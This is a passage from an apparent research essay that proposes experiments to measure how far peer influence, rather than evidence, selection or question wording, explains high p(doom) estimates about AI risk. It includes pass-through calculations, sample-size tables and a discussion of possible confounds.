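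Even that figure is an upper limit because, as Shalizi and Thomas point out, friends may have been alike in ways that the 46 characteristics didn't capture. The overstatement was worst soon after the launch, since the earliest adopters resembled one another most. The first people to worry about AI may also have been unusually alike. They were a small group with similar interests, so their agreement is an especially poor guide to how much they influenced one another.

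An experiment on Facebook let researchers check such adjustments against the real effect of a friend's behaviour. Facebook randomly withheld some of the news-feed stories that would have told a user that a friend had shared a particular link, so researchers could measure the effect by comparing users who saw these stories with users who didn't. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, found that a simple comparison without the experiment overstated the effect by 320%. If the same were true of p(doom), an apparent pass-through of 0.84 would really be 0.2.

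Eckles and Bakshy found that adjusting for age and other demographics hardly helped. Adjusting for users' earlier, closely related behaviour removed 91% of the bias, and using more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, likewise found that ignoring people's earlier choices leads researchers to greatly overestimate peer influence. These findings are consistent with Shalizi and Thomas's proof that such adjustments aren't guaranteed to work. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that the results are less encouraging for rare or new behaviours. Few people have any record of earlier p(doom) estimates, so there is little to adjust for unless someone starts collecting them.

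### What each explanation predicts

Copying, the revelation of hidden views, selection, shared evidence and question wording can each produce a group of people who all say 50%. How the group's estimates would change under other conditions depends on the cause.

| Explanation | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|
| Copying | People who see higher estimates from randomly chosen peers, without reasons, privately give higher estimates themselves weeks later |
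| Revelation | Public statements become more alarmed, but the same people's anonymous estimates stay where they were |
| Selection | People's estimates are already high before they join the group and don't rise afterwards |
| Shared evidence | People who have never met, and have heard nobody's estimate, reach similar figures after reading the same evidence, while people who haven't read it don't |
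| Question wording | The gap between groups shrinks when everyone answers the same question in the same format |

Most existing evidence fits several explanations. For example, the link between familiarity and concern in Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, could come from copying, selection or shared evidence.

A survey at Harvard came closer to a test. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk there, then discussed counterarguments raised by the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They were asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The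 median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most and gained the most confidence. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Selection must explain much of the audience's level of concern, since the median answer was already about 50% at the start. It can't explain why the same people's answers rose within an hour or so. In that time they had heard arguments, seen that a prominent author was very worried, and sat among others who might have been nodding. They may also have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker hoped for, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Nobody can separate these influences without a comparison group. It would have helped to have one group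 read the arguments without learning who wrote them or how worried the author was, and another group learn only the author's estimate.

### Fixing the question and recording first answers

A proper test would start with one definition of catastrophe, one deadline and one answer format. Researchers could use the definition from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, which is an event directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They could set the deadline at 2100, and ask separately how likely superintelligence is by then and how likely catastrophe is if someone builds it. Separate answers would let them distinguish someone who copied Yampolskiy's conditional estimate from someone who changed their mind about the pace of AI progress.

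It would also help to include questions that will have answers fairly soon, so that researchers can check whether the people who moved furthest towards their peers became more or less accurate. The institute asked, for example, whether and when an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the experts' median forecasts implied about a one in six chance by 2031.

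A test that asks people for an estimate more than once should use the same answer format each time, because the format can affect the answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a series of small polls in which about 570 Americans gave a p(doom), read one argument, and answered again. Participants who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions than those who chose from buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who used buttons gave lower estimates even before reading the argument, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable.

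Next, participants would privately record their own impressions before learning what anyone else in the study had said. They would also list the estimates they remembered hearing and the people whose judgement they trusted, which would partly meet Manski's requirement that researchers know whose opinions matter to whom. The impressions would not be fully independent, but researchers could measure later changes against them.

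An existing panel could do this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Matthew Salganik, who ran the music experiment with eight separate worlds, is a co-author. The institute has also begun to repeat questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports new answers to a question that panel members first answered in the summer of 2025.

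### Showing people one another's estimates

The central experiment would show participants the estimates of five other panel members and then ask for their own estimate again. A computer would randomly assign each participant to see either a high set or a low set. If the high set averaged 24% and the low set 3%, the two would be one base-10 unit apart, so the difference between the groups' answers would measure the pass-through. A difference of 0.3 units would mean a pass-through of 0.3.

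Showing participants only high or only low estimates might mislead them about what the panel thinks, even if every figure is real. A fairer version would show each participant the estimates of five panel members chosen at random. Some participants would happen to see mostly high estimates and others mostly low ones.

Half the participants in each group would also read the reasons behind the estimates. The panel members' written explanations provide plenty of material, including the 1.7 million words that Murphy and colleagues analysed. Another group would read reasons without any estimates. If its members changed their own estimates as much as people who saw both, the arguments would explain the change. If people who saw only the estimates changed theirs just as much, copying or anchoring would be the better explanation.

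Testing how arguments affect people's views also requires a control. AI Impacts' polls included a placebo, an "argument" that AI might threaten humanity because it could contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It was among the least effective at raising their estimates, but its other results were similar to those of the real arguments. Without the placebo, researchers might have credited the arguments' content with changes that any paragraph about AI would have caused.

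Participants in the same polls may also have deferred to experts. The argument from expert opinion raised estimates less than any other. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", and one reader suggested that they had simply moved towards this figure. The median participant had started at 11%, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering that estimate. The polls were small and informal, but they show why it matters whether the peer estimate is above or below the participant's own. If a study showed everyone a high figure, researchers could mistake a general upward drift for influence.

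When AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Every group that reads reasons should therefore get the same balance of arguments and counterarguments, unless the test is about that balance.

### Chains and separate groups

Researchers can't tell from a single exposure whether influence dies out or builds up, so they would run several rounds. They would show the first group of participants either high or low peer estimates, show that group's answers to a second group of new people, and so on.

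Suppose the two starting sets differ by one unit and people give the round before them a weight of 0.3. The difference between the two chains then shrinks quickly, to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.03. If people instead see every earlier round and give each a weight of 0.3 as though it were separate evidence, the differences run

1, 0.3, 0.39, 0.51, 0.66, 0.86, 1.11

The effect drops at first and then grows past its original size in the sixth round of participants. Anyone who stopped the study after the first round would measure an effect of 0.3 either way and might wrongly conclude that influence fades. The chains therefore need at least six or seven rounds, and in some of them participants should see the whole history, as people do on the internet.

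Separate groups would test how much depends on accidents at the start. Researchers could give twenty groups of ten the same dossier on AI risk and let each group discuss it alone. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the averages of ten people should vary between groups by about

1 ÷ √10 = 0.32 units

just because different people are in them. If everyone has equal influence, averaging during the discussion leaves this figure unchanged. If each group simply adopts its first speaker's estimate, the figure rises to 1. The music and politics experiments found that early accidents mattered for songs and party positions, but nobody has run the equivalent for p(doom).

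These groups also allow a strict test for a belief cascade. Each member would receive the common dossier and, privately, one more research finding, with a coin flip deciding whether it was alarming or reassuring. In a full cascade, late speakers would report the same estimates whichever kind of finding they received. If the private findings changed their estimates as much as they changed those of people working alone, there would be no cascade, even if the group agreed closely.

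### Newcomers and existing data

Experts who have already taken their colleagues' opinions into account may not change their estimates when shown those opinions again, so an experiment on experts could miss influence that happened years ago. Newcomers are better subjects. Researchers could ask applicants to AI safety training programmes for their estimates before admissions decisions are made, then ask again every few months for several years. An outside organisation would have to collect the answers and withhold them from the people choosing applicants, because applicants might otherwise give the estimate they thought would get them in.

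Comparing people who enter the field with people who don't would show little by itself, since the two groups may have differed all along. Programmes often have more good applicants than places, so they could fill their last places by lottery. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, and a gap that opened later would be due to entering the field. A programme could also assign mentors at random. If some mentors said 10% and others 60%, their log-odds would be 1.1 units apart, and a pass-through of 0.3 would leave their students about a third of a unit apart. This would measure the combined effect of mentors' numbers and arguments, so it can't replace the experiment that separates them.

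Researchers must also keep in touch with the people who leave the field, or the departure of sceptics could look like growing alarm.

Some of this work could start now with data from the 2022 forecasting tournament, whose participants made solo forecasts before meeting their teams. An analyst could check whether people later moved towards their teammates' solo forecasts. Teammates could not yet have influenced one another when they made those forecasts, which removes the circularity in Manski's problem. The comparison is fair only if the organisers formed the teams at random or by a rule that the analyst can allow for. A lack of movement would also be hard to interpret, because forecasts moved so little in the tournament as a whole.

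For public statements on social media, Shalizi and Thomas suggest splitting a network into random halves many times and testing whether one half's past predicts the other half's future. In their model, it does so on average only if there is real influence. They admit that the test might rarely detect anything. News that reached some people before others could also produce a false positive.

### How many people it would take

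Suppose researchers want to detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise from 5% to 9.5%. On the base-10 scale, this is a difference of 0.3. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people needed in each of two groups is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ 0.3²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimates in log-odds, and r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. With an SD of 1 and no earlier answers, the formula gives about 174 people per group. If researchers recorded earlier answers and r is 0.8, about 63 per group are enough, because the analysis can subtract most of the differences that already existed between people.

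An SD of 1 may be too low. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates from superforecasters and AI experts ranged from about one in a million to 37%. If the estimates followed a bell curve in log-odds, their SD would be about 1.75.

| SD of estimates | People per group, no earlier answers | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 | 63 | 33 |
| 1.75 | 534 | 192 | 101 |

The expert panel has 339 members, slightly fewer than the 348 needed for two groups of 174 but more than enough for two groups of 63. Showing people randomly drawn peers instead of deliberately high or low sets would raise the total from 126 to about 157, which seems a small increase for a design that misleads no one. With the larger SD and a correlation of 0.8, two groups would need 384 people, more than the whole panel.

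Finer questions need far more people. Testing whether reasons change the effect of peer estimates by 0.3 units would take about 504 people, even with an SD of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because researchers would have to compare two differences. A larger pool exists, since 1,321 AI researchers answered the 2023 survey question that Kestin and Soares adapted for their audience. But people with very high estimates are much scarcer. At the 2026 summit of leaders in the field, only about fifteen of the 59 respondents gave 50% or more.

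Group discussions need even more experts, because people who have talked to one another no longer count as separate cases. If opinions within groups of ten have a correlation of 0.3, all 339 members provide about as much information as 92 independent people. Students or members of the public would have to fill most of the chains and discussion groups, with a few groups of experts to check whether experts behave differently.

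### How much of a rise influence could supply

Once researchers have measured a pass-through, they can estimate how much of a rise it explains. Suppose a group has gone from 3% to 95%. In natural logarithms, which most statistical software uses, this is a move from −3.5 to +2.9, or 6.4 units. (On the base-10 scale it is 2.8 units, and the shares below are the same.) In Manski's model, social influence supplies b times the group's total movement. If the average total pass-through is 0.3, influence supplies

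0.3 × 6.4 = 1.9 units

and something else must supply the other 4.5. That could be evidence, new members or a change in the question. On their own, these other causes would have taken the group from 3% to 73%, which is already a very high estimate. Influence then accounts for the rest of the climb to 95%.

The value of 0.3 is a guess based on experiments in which people give a numerical estimate, receive advice and answer again. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser seemed bad, 37% when they knew nothing special about the adviser, and 48% when the adviser seemed good. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, mention a usual average of about 30%. None of these figures measures pass-through for p(doom) in log-odds.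 Participants also had little reason to care about their first answers, whereas many AI researchers have defended theirs in public.

The result depends heavily on the pass-through.

| Pass-through | Share of the rise due to influence | Where other causes alone would have taken the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 95% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 5.6% |

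At a pass-through of 0.9, evidence that justified a rise from 3% to 5.6% would raise the group's estimate to 95%, because each person's increase raises everyone else's estimate, which raises that person's again. As the pass-through approaches one, small differences in it have large effects. The group multiplies the effect of outside evidence by ten at 0.9 and by twenty at 0.95. At one, the group's estimate keeps rising without settling, and above one it rises even faster.

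The calculation assumes that people shift their estimates in proportion to how far their peers' estimates are from their own, and that the group's estimates have had time to settle. Either assumption may be false. People at 3% might follow colleagues at 10% but dismiss anyone at 95%, so the pass-through would be high for small differences and low for large ones. An experiment that tested only moderate differences would then overstate the influence of extreme estimates. Researchers could check for this by showing some participants peer estimates half a unit from their own and others peer estimates two units away.

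### What would refute the cascade explanation

Researchers should publish the specific claim they will test before they collect any data, because almost any result can be made to fit a vague claim that people influence one another. A suitable claim would be that social influence, rather than evidence or selection, accounts for most of the rise to very high estimates. In the linear model, this means a total pass-through above 0.5.

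The claim would fail if the whole margin of error around the measured pass-through lay below 0.5. Two groups of 63 people would be too small to show this. If they found a pass-through of 0.3, the margin of error would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. Assuming an SD of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a true value of 0.3, a study would need about 283 people in total for an 80% chance of ruling out 0.5, and the expert panel is just large enough.

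The claim would also be refuted if people who end up with very high estimates already had them before they met anyone in the field. Colleagues could not then have produced those estimates, though books and articles might have. The case for a cascade would be much weaker if separate groups reading the same dossier differed no more than expected by chance, and if members' private findings affected their reports as strongly as such findings affected the reports of people working alone.

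There would be strong evidence for the cascade explanation if pass-through in newcomers were above 0.5, chains grew instead of fading, and separate groups settled on very different figures. A pass-through of 0.3 would mean that influence plays a real but secondary role. Researchers should say beforehand how they would describe such a result, because supporters and opponents of the cascade explanation could both claim that it supports their view.

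### What could go wrong

A participant who has just seen "60%" may type a higher number without becoming more worried. To measure this anchoring, researchers could show another group the same figures labelled as something irrelevant, such as chances of rain. If peer estimates moved people by 0.3 units and rain forecasts moved them by 0.2, only 0.1 would be due to the peers. Researchers could also ask again a few weeks later in a different format, or ask people to divide a real donation between AI safety and another cause, since anchoring on a percentage shouldn't much affect how they split the money.

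Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, or worry that colleagues will learn their answers. Anonymity reduces the second problem. For especially sensitive questions, each participant could toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether their estimate is at least 50%. If 60% of participants say yes, about 50% said so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of all participants have estimates of at least 50%. Nobody can tell whether a particular person said yes because of the coin or because of their estimate. This method needs a much larger sample, because the coin determines about half the answers.

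Estimates of exactly zero, which some participants in the 2022 tournament gave, have no log-odds. The usual remedy is to substitute a tiny number, but this can distort the average. If the average participant in a group of 63 is at 1%, recording one person's zero as one in a quadrillion lowers the group's average log-odds by about 0.2 units, two-thirds of the effect the study is meant to detect. Researchers could ask people who answer zero whether they mean less than one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion. They could also compare medians, which hardly depend on how they treat the zeros. Estimates of exactly 100% need the same treatment.

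Experts in a small field talk to one another, so someone in the low group may hear what the high group saw. If a fifth of the participants in each group learn the other group's figures and give both sets equal weight, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth, and the study needs about 197 people instead of 126. Assigning whole organisations to the same group would make this less common, but there are few organisations, and people who work at the same one may already share views.

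The hardest problem is that five numbers on a screen are a poor imitation of life among worried colleagues. Someone who moves 30% of the way towards them on Monday might move another 30% of the remaining distance on Tuesday. After three such exposures the total would be

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Researchers who show people their peers' estimates only once can't measure how long the effect lasts or the total effect of repeated exposure. People might return to their old estimate within a week, or ignore figures they have already heard. Researchers could show some participants new peer estimates every month for a year, and others only once, then question everyone again six months after the last exposure. Only the study of newcomers, though, can measure how an estimate changes when someone's friends, employer and mentor all think the world is probably ending.
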